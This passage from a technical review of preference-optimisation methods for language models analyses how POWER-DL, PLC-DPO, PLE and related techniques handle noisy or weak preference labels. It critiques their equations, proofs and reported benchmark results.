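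Rashidinejad and Tian's Theorem 2 describes what happens when the model and the labels move together. On pairs with low coverage, meaning a small $c$, the model's preference stays close to where it began. On pairs with high coverage, the theorem has the distance between the learned preference and the recorded one shrinking exponentially with training time. The equations make the reason easy to see. Every change in $d$ comes with a proportional change in the label, and both stop once the label is stationary, which leaves

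$$d_{\text{final}}-d_0=\frac{\alpha c}{\gamma}\,\big(\mu-p_{\text{final}}\big)$$

For the 80/20 pair and an undecided model, this gives:

| Speed of the model relative to the label ($\alpha c/\gamma$) | Final preference for the first answer |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.1% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 100 | 79% |

The contrast between rare and frequent pairs holds, but the bound for frequent pairs is too optimistic over long training. For any fixed $\gamma$ above zero, the preference stays below 80 per cent, and it comes close only when the label changes very slowly.

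### Coverage when every pair has one verdict

Preference datasets for language models seldom contain hundreds of verdicts on the same two answers. Rashidinejad and Tian trained language models in four settings. In two of them, they sampled five or ten answers to each prompt and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring, so each prompt had one pair of answers with a single verdict.

With a single verdict, $\mu$ is 1, so the stationary label becomes $(p-0)/(1-0) = p$, the model's current probability that the recorded winner is better. The update is then the same as in iterative data smoothing, except that a doubtful pair falls back to the starting model's preference instead of to indifference. An undecided model still moves the label from 1 to 0.95, but the 0.95 no longer reflects how often judges agreed.

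Theorem 2 is of little use here. The rate in its exponential bound is at most a multiple of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is zero when all the verdicts agree or there is only one. And $c$ is the same tiny number for every pair, so counting comparisons can't distinguish reliable labels from doubtful ones.

In a neural network, whether a pair's label stays high depends on the other pairs, because training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar answers elsewhere. If many pairs in the dataset favour an explanation with a cause over one without, they also raise the model's preference for A over B, and the label on that pair stays high. An unusual pair gets no such support, so its label falls towards the starting model's preference. Coverage then means how many other examples push the model in the same direction on this pair. This is a plausible explanation of why the method could work, but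 nobody has proved it. Rashidinejad and Tian leave extending their label analysis to more general models for future work.

### How much the moving labels add

Because POWER-DL changes both the loss and the labels, its lead over DPO doesn't reveal the effect of the labels, which only a comparison with POWER can isolate. Rashidinejad and Tian ran both on Llama 3 8B. In the "base" settings, the starting model had only had supervised fine-tuning and learned from an existing preference dataset. In the "instruct" settings, they started from Meta's finished chat model and built the pairs from its own answers, which a reward model scored. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions with a language model as judge, after a correction for the judge's liking for long answers:

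| Setting | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL | Gain from the rest of the method | Gain from dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.52 | 29.57 | 31.52 | 11.05 | 1.95 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.87 | 43.52 | 47.16 | 2.65 | 3.64 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.53 | 23.72 | 27.00 | 1.19 | 3.28 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.20 | 46.93 | 48.97 | 2.73 | 2.04 |

The labels help in all four settings, by 2 to 3.6 points. In the first setting they account for only 15 per cent of a 13-point lead over DPO, and in the third for nearly three-quarters of a much smaller lead. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, they add between 1.3 and 3.5 points. Conservative DPO, which gives every pair the same soft label, changed DPO's AlpacaEval score by between −1.5 and +1.4 points, so there is some reason to think it is worthwhile to let labels differ between pairs and change during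 training. However, POWER-DL has one more hyperparameter to tune than POWER, $\gamma$, which could explain part of these small gains.

In the table, the gain from dynamic labels is larger for the chat model on HelpSteer2 but smaller on UltraFeedback. This doesn't support the theoretical prediction that dynamic labels should matter most when the starting model is strong and has more performance to lose. Better evidence of protection comes from skills that preference training doesn't target. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) sometimes made the starting model much worse, whereas POWER-DL kept its performance steady or improved it by up to 7 points. But this comparison again tests the whole method, not the labels alone.

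### Reversing labels as well as softening them

When a pair's label is reversed, switching it back recovers the correct preference. ROPO, a method from 2024, instead combined a loss designed for noisy labels with repeated filtering, which removed suspicious pairs from training. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) object in *PLC-DPO* that filtering throws useful data away. Their method, posterior label correction, decides again at every training step whether to follow a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie.

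The evidence is $m$, the same margin between recorded winner and loser that DPO's loss uses. The correction then runs as follows:

1. Subtract the average margin of recent pairs from $m$ and divide by their standard deviation. The result, $z$, is high when the model agrees with the label more than usual and low when it agrees less.
2. Turn $z$ into three weights that sum to 1. Apart from fixed starting weights, they are proportional to

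$$q_{\text{clean}}\propto e^{z/\tau_1},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto e^{-z/\tau_1},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

3. Combine three losses with these weights, treating the weights as constants so that the model can't lower its loss by changing them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}=q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

4. Mix the result with ordinary DPO. The more one of the three weights dominates, the larger the share of the corrected loss. During the first 7 per cent of training this share is zero.

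In the main experiments, $\tau_1$ was 0.55 and $\tau_2$ was 1.15. With these values and equal starting weights, a pair one standard deviation below the average gets weights of 2 per cent for a clean label, 91 per cent for a reversed one and 6 per cent for a tie. After the mixing step at full strength, about 26 per cent of the total loss still favours the recorded label and 70 per cent favours the opposite one.

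Because $z$ is relative to other pairs, PLC-DPO can reverse a label even when the model already favours the recorded winner. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a $z$ of −1. The model favours the recorded winner with 73 per cent probability, yet the loss now mostly trains it to favour the other answer. Some pairs always fall below the average, so any dataset, however clean, contains candidates for reversal under this rule.

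A gentler alternative to revising the label is to revise the margin that the model has to reach. SimPO's loss has the form $\ell(m-g)$, with one fixed target margin $g$ for all pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun et al., 2025) sets the target separately for each pair. A lower target shrinks the gradient from a doubtful label but can't reverse it, because $\ell(m-g)$ always falls as $m$ rises, so a wrong label still trains the model toward the wrong preference.

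To compare such methods under known noise, Cho and colleagues swapped the two answers in 5 to 30 per cent of UltraFeedback's pairs at random and trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the result. The scores are win rates on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, with a reward model as judge, against a model that DPO had trained on the original labels:

| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
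| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dynamic target margins | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |

Even with 30 per cent of the labels swapped, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the original labels. But Vicuna has only 80 prompts, and when Cho and colleagues repeated training on the original labels with three random seeds, PLC-DPO's score on it varied with a standard deviation of 7 points. That variation could account for the odd peak at 20 per cent noise. In the same repeated runs, ROPO scored slightly higher than PLC-DPO on the 2,000 test prompts of UltraFeedback, at 55.8 against 54.8.

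Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a win rate of 60.5 per cent against DPO, compared with 55.5 per cent for the next-best method. On two datasets with comparatively clean labels, it averaged just over 50 per cent, about even with DPO. Removing the option to reverse a label lowered its average on four benchmarks from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the option to declare a tie lowered it only to 57.6 per cent.

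### When the surprising label is right

All these methods detect doubtful labels by comparing them with the model's predictions, so they can mistake a correct label for an error when it contradicts many others. Suppose that most pairs about food favour advice to use the fridge, but one is correctly labelled in favour of answer C, which warns that bread goes stale faster there. The model learns from the majority and gives C a 20 per cent chance of being better. Iterative data smoothing, with $\gamma$ at 0.7, lowers the label from 1 to 0.44 after one epoch and 0.27 after two. The label now marks C as the worse answer, so the dataset no longer contains the one example that could have corrected the model.

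The original three-answer example has the same problem. The lone comparison was right 73 per cent of the time, and ignoring it did little harm only because the third answer was poor. If the third answer had been the best, the same caution would have hidden it.

PLC-DPO's own diagnostics give the objection some support. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Cho and colleagues swapped labels on what they call hard pairs and checked whether the method then gave those pairs larger reversal weights than the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen swapped pair ranks above a randomly chosen untouched one, so that guessing scores 0.5:

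| Share of labels swapped | AUROC | Average reversal weight, swapped pairs | Average reversal weight, untouched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

At noise levels up to 20 per cent, the ranking was worse than guessing. At 5 per cent noise, reversal was the favoured action for 26 per cent of all pairs, most of which nobody had tampered with.

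Cho and colleagues reply that a label nobody has flipped may still be wrong. On 8,000 unaltered pairs from UltraFeedback, a separate reward model's ranking differed from the dataset's label in 23 per cent of cases, and PLC-DPO's reversal weights predicted these differences with an AUROC of 0.78. In another run with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the weights identified the flipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.73. The method can evidently detect some errors, but the same reward model also judged most of the comparisons behind the win rates, so its agreement with the reversals isn't independent evidence that the training improved the answers. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO still did better than DPO, with 57 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 61 per cent on Vicuna, though ROPO did about as well on AlpacaEval 2.

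Delaying correction until the model has learned the main patterns also helps, because fewer early mistakes become targets. In the run with 20 per cent noise, the first fifth of training contributed only 2 per cent of PLC-DPO's total correction. Lengthening the initial stretch of ordinary DPO from 7 to 30 per cent of training left the detection of flipped labels unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0 to 73.6. On the original labels, removing both the initial stretch and the check on confidence cut the average on the four benchmarks from 59.0 to 48.9, slightly below DPO's average. But delay doesn't protect a correct label that the rest of the dataset contradicts, because the contradiction only becomes clearer as training continues.

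POWER-DL limits the damage in a different way. Where the data are thin, it returns to the starting model's preference instead of teaching the opposite of the label, so a wrong guess only means that the model fails to learn from that pair. This works well if the starting model is better than the data, and Rashidinejad and Tian advise setting $\gamma$ according to which of the two is better. The protection is weaker when each pair has only one judgment, because training on other pairs can push the model's preference well below its starting point, and the label will then move with it.

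None of the replies addresses errors that the model and its reference share. Cho and colleagues concede that the margin may be misleading in that case, a mild form of the "delusional agent" problem that Reed and colleagues warned about. The same risk applies to methods that also have the model label new pairs, such as Spread Preference Annotation, and these methods have fewer outside labels to correct such errors.

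Revising labels also can't improve the answers. Cho and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, an older dataset with noisy labels and weaker answers. Every method eventually made the model worse. They attribute this to training answers that were worse than what the starting model could already write. The decline took longest to appear with PLC-DPO. About 45 per cent of the way through training, its win rate on prompts like those in the training data was 87.8 per cent, against 62.0 to 73.8 per cent for the other methods, but it fell later in the run.

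## Choosing the loss by the quality gap between two generated answers

Progressively Label Enhancement (PLE), the method of Liu and colleagues, has the model write new answers throughout training instead of relabelling old ones. A reward model scores the quality of two answers to each query, and PLE applies one loss if the scores are clearly different and another if they are similar.

Liu and colleagues described PLE in a preprint revised in October 2024. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published their paper in July 2025. The preprint's formulas and proof appear to contain several small mistakes, which the final version may have corrected.

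### Using the answers that RAFT discards

Liu and colleagues object that earlier methods waste much of the text they generate. One of their examples is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a 2023 method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and only the high-scoring ones join the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. If four answers to the bread question score 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5, and RAFT keeps only the best, it discards the 0.9 answer, which might also have made a good demonstration, and the −0.5 answer, which might have served as an example of what to avoid.

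The objection applies to RAFT more than to the standard methods. PPO makes low-scoring answers less likely, and DPO has a rejected answer in every pair, so both already train on poor answers. Discarding answers is a serious waste only if generating them takes a large share of the compute.

PLE needs two answers that are likely to differ in quality, and it gets them without a stronger model through principle-guided generation, which means putting written rules in front of the query. Sun and colleagues had used such rules in 2023 to align a model with little human supervision. PLE has three: be ethical and steer users away from illegal or harmful topics, be informative and accurate, and be helpful and engaging. Training then runs as follows:

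1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations and set a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.2 in the experiments.
2. Take a batch of queries. For each query $x$, have the model write a plain answer $y$ and then a guided answer $y'$, with the principles in front of the query.
3. Score both with the reward model. Call the scores $s$ and $s'$, and the reward gap $g=s'-s$.
4. If $g$ is above $\tau$, apply a ranking loss, which raises the probability of the guided answer and lowers that of the plain one.
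5. If $g$ is at or below $\tau$, treat the answers as similar in quality and train on both, with weights that depend on their scores.
6. Lower $\tau$ and continue with the next batch.

Both losses use the guided answer's probability given only the query, so the model learns to give that answer without the principles. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model helps with a question about embezzlement when the prompt omits the principles but declines when it includes them, so the ranking loss applies. When asked what to wear to a job interview, the model gives good advice either way, so both answers go into the weighted loss.

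In the bread example, the plain answer early in training might be that bread dries out, which scores 1.0, while the guided answer mentions starch and scores 1.5. The gap is 0.5, so training uses the ranking loss. Later, the plain answer also mentions starch, the scores are 2.9 and 3.0, and the gap of 0.1 is below the original threshold.

### Both losses push one answer down

The preprint gives the two losses for a single query as

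$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\big[\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}=-\big[w\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+w'\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

with the weights

$$w=\frac{2e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{s'}}-1,\qquad w'=\frac{2e^{s'}}{e^{s}+e^{s'}}-1$$

The fractions $e^{s}/(e^{s}+e^{s'})$ and $e^{s'}/(e^{s}+e^{s'})$ add up to 1. Doubling them gives 2, and subtracting 1 from each leaves 0, so the two weights always cancel. Putting each weight over a common denominator gives

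$$w'=\frac{e^{s'}-e^{s}}{e^{s'}+e^{s}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right),\qquad w=-\tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is close to its input when the input is small. If the gap is 0.1, the guided answer has a weight of 0.05 and the plain answer a weight of −0.05. A negative weight makes an answer less likely, so the loss that is supposed to use both answers pushes one of them down. If the two scores are equal, both weights are zero and the model learns nothing from either answer, however good they are.

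Substituting these weights into the weighted loss gives the ranking loss multiplied by $\tanh(g/2)$. PLE therefore has one loss with a variable strength:

$$\mathcal{L}=-k(g)\,\big[\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad k(g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g>\tau\\ \tanh(g/2) & \text{if } g\le\tau\end{cases}$$

The threshold decides only where the strength jumps to 1:

| Reward gap $g$ | Strength when $\tau$ is 0.20 | Strength when $\tau$ is 0.07 |
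|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the push becomes ten times as strong as soon as the gap crosses that value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that the guided answer would win 55 per cent of comparisons, so the full push starts at a very weak preference. Above the threshold, the push is the same for a gap of 0.25 as for a gap of 3.

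The rule also treats the two answers unequally. When the guided answer scores a full point higher, the strength is 1, but when it scores a full point lower, the strength in favour of the plain answer is only 0.46. This is because the rule has only an upper threshold, so the pair with the worse guided answer goes into the loss for answers of similar quality. Following the principles can make an answer worse, for instance if the model lectures a user who asked a harmless question, and PLE corrects this less strongly than it rewards an equal improvement.

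Removing the doubling and the subtraction would give the weighted loss the behaviour that Liu and colleagues describe. At a gap of 0.1, the weights would be about 0.52 and 0.48, and the model would imitate both answers. The weights would also add up to 1, as they normally do in label enhancement. The change matters because imitation lowers the probability of other answers only indirectly, because all probabilities must add up to 1. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) contrasts this with pairwise preference losses, which all explicitly raise the probability of one answer and lower that of the other, and differ only in how strongly they do so. By that classification, PLE's printed loss is entirely pairwise.

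### Probabilities in place of their logarithms

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use the logarithm of an answer's probability, whereas PLE's losses, as printed, use the probability itself. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the probability of a whole answer is tiny. If the model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability of one half, the answer's probability is about $8\times10^{-31}$, and the gradient is smaller than the log-probability's gradient by that factor. An answer ten tokens shorter would have a gradient about a thousand times as large. The models in the experiments could write up to 1,024 tokens, so they would learn almost nothing from the losses as printed, except from very short answers.

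Liu and colleagues probably used logarithms in practice. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) notes that ranking losses usually score an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. But with logarithms, the PLE loss has no minimum, because the log-probability of the weaker answer can fall forever, and the printed objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* argues that several earlier ranking losses, including DPO, also fail to constrain the push against weaker answers. DPO at least weakens its push on a pair as the model learns to rank it correctly. In PLE, the strength of the push depends only on the pair's reward gap, which doesn't change as the model learns.

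Generating new answers gives some protection, because a model that has learned to avoid a bad answer seldom generates it again. The printed algorithm removes part of this protection by adding each batch of answers to a growing dataset and training on the whole dataset at every step. After 100 steps, the model would have processed 5,050 batches' worth of pairs, though only 100 batches were new. Answers from the first step would still be in the dataset, and these old pairs are as outdated as those in any static dataset.

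### A threshold that follows a timetable

Liu and colleagues lower the threshold because they expect the model's plain answers to score almost as well as its guided ones once it has learned the principles. A threshold suited to the large early gaps would then assign nearly every pair to the weighted loss. With a lower threshold, the ranking loss also applies to pairs with smaller gaps.

The printed rule, however, doesn't keep lowering the threshold. It sets

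$$\tau_t=\tau_0\cdot\alpha$$

where $\tau_0$ is the initial threshold of 0.2 and $\alpha$ is a decay factor of 0.9. The step number $t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the threshold drops to 0.18 after the first step and stays there. The algorithm repeats the same formula. Since Liu and colleagues describe a progressive reduction, they evidently intended $\tau_t=\tau_0\cdot\alpha^t$, which gives about 0.07 after ten steps, 0.02 after twenty and 0.001 after fifty.

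Under the intended rule, if training runs for hundreds of steps, the threshold falls to nearly zero early on. After that, the model is trained toward the guided answer at full strength whenever that answer scores even slightly higher. A pair of answers that a person couldn't tell apart then counts as much as a pair in which one answer refuses to help with fraud and the other gives instructions for committing it. The weighted loss applies only when the two answers tie or the guided answer scores lower.

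As the threshold falls over time, the targets for old pairs also change. For example, a stored pair with a gap of 0.15 starts with a strength of 0.07. After three reductions, the threshold is 0.146 and the pair's strength becomes 1, even though nobody has rejudged the answers and the reward model would give them the same scores as before.

A pair's loss depends only partly on the model's current quality. The reward gap depends on the model's answers, but the threshold follows a timetable fixed in advance. It would fall at the same rate if the model improved twice as fast or stopped improving. Liu and colleagues' statement to general readers that the model chooses its training "based on how well it performs" is therefore only partly right.

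PLE could easily use a threshold that tracks training progress, such as the median gap in the current batch, which would always send half the pairs to each loss. PLC-DPO already compares a pair's margin with the average of recent pairs. A median threshold would adapt to the speed of learning, but it would also treat the wider half of the gaps as large even when all of them were trivial.

The reward model's errors are another reason to be careful with small gaps. Suppose that its error in measuring a gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the guided answer is actually worse by 0.1. The measured gap will exceed a threshold of 0.2 in 27 per cent of such cases and a threshold of 0.07 in 37 per cent. Each time, PLE pushes the model at full strength in the wrong direction. Lowering the threshold as the real differences shrink therefore makes these mistakes more common.

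### From image labels to language models

PLE's theoretical argument for lowering the threshold is adapted from Zhang and colleagues' proof for progressive label correction, in which a pure region grows step by step. *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which all three PLE researchers co-wrote, already contained a similar proof. In partial label learning, each example comes with several candidate labels, and the paper's method removes false ones as the classifier improves.

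Liu and colleagues adapt the idea by defining a pure level set. The set contains all queries whose reward gap is at least $e$, and it is pure if the model gives the guided answer a higher probability than the plain one on every query in it. The model's ranking then agrees with the reward model's throughout the set. A smaller $e$ gives a larger set.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- On any answer, the difference between the model's probability and the best model's is at most $a$ times the share of wrongly ranked queries among those with a larger reward gap, plus $\varepsilon/6$. Here $a$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.
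- Reward gaps are spread fairly evenly. Their density always lies between two constants, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, whose ratio $c_{\max}/c_{\min}$ is $l$.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best model gives each answer a probability equal to its reward.

Suppose that the region is pure down to $e$ and the method lowers the limit to $e_{\text{new}}$. Any wrongly ranked queries must lie in the strip between the two values. If $r$ is the guided answer's reward, the spread of the gaps ensures that

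$$\text{share ranked wrongly}\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}\,(e-e_{\text{new}})}{c_{\min}\,(r-e)}$$

If the strip is no wider than $\varepsilon(r-e)/(3la)$, this share is at most $\varepsilon/(3a)$. By the first assumption, the model's error on each answer is then at most $\varepsilon/3+\varepsilon/6=\varepsilon/2$. If two true probabilities differ by more than $\varepsilon$, errors of at most $\varepsilon/2$ in each can't reverse their order. The model therefore also ranks the answers to the new queries correctly as long as $e_{\text{new}}$ is above $\varepsilon$, so the region grows.

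The paper's Lemma 5.2 shows that each pass increases $r-e$ by a factor of at least $1+\varepsilon/(6al)$. Repeating the pass until $e$ reaches $\varepsilon$ leads to the main result, Theorem 5.3. The theorem also requires a region that is pure for the starting model, with an initial limit of at least $(a+\varepsilon/6)/(1+a)$.

The third assumption can't hold for a language model in general. Two answers to the same question might each deserve a reward of 0.9, but their probabilities can't add up to 1.8. The assumption also conflicts with the paper's definition of the best model as the one with the highest expected reward, since such a model would put all its probability on the top-scoring answers. A classifier avoids the problem because its output is already the probability of a label.

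The proof also doesn't describe the method that Liu and colleagues ran. It assumes that each pass finds the exact minimum of the ranking loss, and it leaves out the weighted loss. In the proof, the threshold falls in increasingly large steps, whereas multiplying by 0.9 makes the steps smaller. The proof's threshold stops at $\varepsilon$, but the intended schedule has no floor and would fall below a tolerance of 0.1 after seven reductions. The starting threshold of 0.2 satisfies the theorem at that tolerance only if $a$ is below about 0.23, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate $a$.

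Even if every assumption holds, the printed theorem promises little:

$$P\big(|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi^\star(y\mid x)|>\varepsilon/2\big)\;\le\;1-c_{\min}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best model. If $c_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the model may miss the tolerance in up to 95 per cent of cases. Tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the figure to 99.5 per cent. The corresponding result of Zhang and colleagues is far stronger, since it has nearly all the final labels correct.

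The weak bound appears to come from a reversed inequality at the end of the proof. The earlier steps establish a small error for queries whose gap is above the final threshold, but the last step counts the queries below it. Counting the right ones gives

$$P\big(|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi^\star(y\mid x)|>\varepsilon/2\big)\;\le\;c_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

With $c_{\max}$ at 1.5, at most 15 per cent of cases would miss the tolerance when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and at most 1.5 per cent when it is 0.01. The argument aims for this kind of guarantee, but it holds only if the guided answer never scores below the plain one, because the region covers only positive gaps. $\pi^\star$ is best according to the reward model, so the theorem would guarantee agreement with the reward model's preferences, including its mistaken ones.

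### The results on helpful and harmless dialogue

Liu and colleagues tested PLE on HH, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, with 161,000 training examples. They started every method from the base version of Llama 3 8B and trained only a small set of added parameters. RAFT sampled four answers per prompt, and PLE sampled two. They ran the other methods with the default settings of public software, after trying some other settings and finding no significant difference.

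The evaluation uses two measures. The first is the average score that a reward model gives to the trained model's answers on test queries. The second is perplexity on the HH test set, which measures how badly the model predicts existing text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Method | Average reward | Perplexity |
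|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.80 | 14.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.34 | 8.42 |
| DPO | −0.96 | 15.59 |
| PPO | −0.87 | 16.35 |
| RAFT | −0.82 | 8.52 |
| PLE | −0.75 | 8.45 |

PLE has the highest reward, but it leads RAFT by only 0.07. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, PLE would win about 52 per cent of comparisons with RAFT. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the preprint gives the number of test queries as 1,024 in one place and 2,048 in another. If the scores of individual answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the lead would be 1.6 standard errors with 1,024 queries and 2.2 with 2,048, before counting variation between training runs.

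The methods' ranking doesn't fit well with the argument that discarding low-scoring answers is wasteful. RAFT discards them but did better than PPO and DPO, which learn from them. PLE did slightly better than RAFT, but it also differs in its loss, its principles and the way it collects answers, so the gain may have nothing to do with using weaker answers.

DPO and PPO, which both explicitly make some answers less likely, ended with higher perplexity than the base model. RAFT, which trains only by imitation, stayed within 0.1 of supervised fine-tuning, and PLE stayed closer still. PLE's result is surprising because its printed loss always makes one answer less likely. Liu and colleagues' code may have used more imitation than their formulas do, but the formulas could also be accurate if the starting points or the amount of training differed between methods.

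As a check that didn't depend on reward scores, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and five people compare answers to 50 test queries. Claude Sonnet judged each pair twice, once in each order, and an answer had to win both times to count as the winner. Both Claude Sonnet and the human judges favoured PLE over each baseline. However, ignoring ties, a model no better than its rival would still win on 30 or more of the 50 queries by chance about one time in ten.

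Human judgments matter here because Liu and colleagues don't name the reward model or mention a separate one for testing. If the same reward model picked PLE's targets and produced the averages in the table, PLE had an advantage over supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which never train on that model's scores. PPO and RAFT optimise reward scores, so the comparison with them is fairer if all three methods used the same reward model.

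Liu and colleagues also plotted the average scores of the plain and guided answers during training. Both rose, and the gap between them shrank. They take this to confirm that the threshold should fall. But PLE trains the model to give the guided answer without the principles, so the gap should shrink with a fixed threshold too. Judging by the reward model's scores, the model absorbed the principles, but the curves don't show whether lowering the threshold helped.

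The preprint doesn't report results for PLE with the threshold fixed at 0.2 or at zero, for PLE without the weighted loss, or for the fine-tuned model with the principles left in its prompt. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the higher reward comes from the principles, the contrast between answers or the changing threshold.

### Narrowing the gap within each pair

*Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did test a schedule against a fixed setting. Like PLE, its method has the model answer two versions of the prompt, but no judge scores the answers. One version asks for an answer that deserves 10 out of 10, and the other for an answer that deserves a lower score. The first answer becomes the chosen one and the second the rejected one.

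They avoided a judge because small models judge poorly. When they had Mistral 7B rate its own answers on a five-point scale, it gave about 80 per cent of them a 4, which leaves little to build preference pairs from. Their argument that asking works better than judging starts from Bayes' rule. If the model associates answers with scores, then asking for a score $r$ should change its distribution to

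$$\pi(y\mid x,r)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma\,(f(x,y)-r)^2}$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the answer's true quality and $\gamma$ expresses how closely the model's idea of a score follows it. The request favours answers whose quality is near $r$.

Training takes three rounds with SimPO's loss, and the requested score for the rejected answer rises each round. Xu and colleagues describe the scores as 3, 5 and 9, but their results list 3, 5 and 7. They reason that a model soon learns to tell a very bad answer from a good one and then needs harder comparisons to keep improving. PLE lowers the threshold for a full push to account for shrinking gaps, whereas this method shrinks the gaps on purpose. Neither schedule depends on the model's performance.

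Their test compared the rising scores with a score that stayed at 3 throughout. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B:

| Requested score for the rejected answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Rising: 3, 5, 7 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 25.9 |

The second and third rounds added 2.5 points with a rising score but almost nothing with a fixed one, so narrowing the gap accounts for 2.2 points of the final result. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the difference was only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Xu and colleagues ran this test on one model and don't report repeated runs.

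Xu and colleagues also scored the answers with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a public reward model not used in the method's training. Asking for a higher score produced better answers on average. Over the three rounds, both the chosen and the rejected answers improved and the gap between them narrowed, much like PLE's two curves. They name two possible causes, the model's progress and their own change to the prompts, but the figures don't separate them.

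Another of their tests left the request for a perfect answer in the prompt without further training. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.5 to 22.5, compared with 23.4 after the first round, so the prompt alone gave about half of that round's gain. It lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.0 to 5.5, partly because the model's answers began to include the claim that they were ten-point answers. PLE's principles might have a similar effect when left in the prompt.

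Omitting the judge becomes riskier as the requested scores get closer. Suppose the model has two possible answers to a query, initially equally likely and worth 10 and 5 points, and that $\gamma$ is 0.05. Among pairs whose answers differ, the chosen answer is the worse one in 3 per cent of cases when the score requested in the rejected prompt is 3, 18 per cent when it is 7, and 38 per cent when it is 9. A reward model would detect some of these reversals, and PLE would push them in the other direction, though less strongly.

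Narrowing the gap seems to contradict evidence from static datasets, where models learned more from pairs with a wide quality gap. Timing may partly explain the difference. Geng and colleagues measured the effect of the gap after one period of training on fixed answers. Xu and colleagues kept the wide gap for the first round and narrowed it only after the model had trained on those easy comparisons, when they have little influence on further training with a loss like DPO's.

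## Replacing weak demonstrations with better generated answers

Preference training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate its demonstrations, including their mistakes. Softening a preference label or choosing a different loss doesn't correct those demonstrations. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue that when people can't supervise a task reliably, their comparisons are better used to improve the demonstrations than to train the model further.

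Iterative label refinement (ILR) uses a judge to compare a demonstration with a new answer from the model. If the judge prefers the new answer, ILR replaces the demonstration with it. ILR then trains a fresh model on the revised dataset by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The "label" in the name is the demonstrated answer, not a preference label.

### Why DPO stalls under weak supervision

Ye and colleagues used small models as stand-ins for fallible people, on tasks with known correct answers so that they could measure the damage from bad supervision. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half the training questions and had it write demonstrations for the other half. They trained a second copy of the small model as a judge, teaching it to pick the correct answer over a worse one from an earlier stage of the first copy's training. They then trained a larger model on the demonstrations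 and the judge's verdicts.

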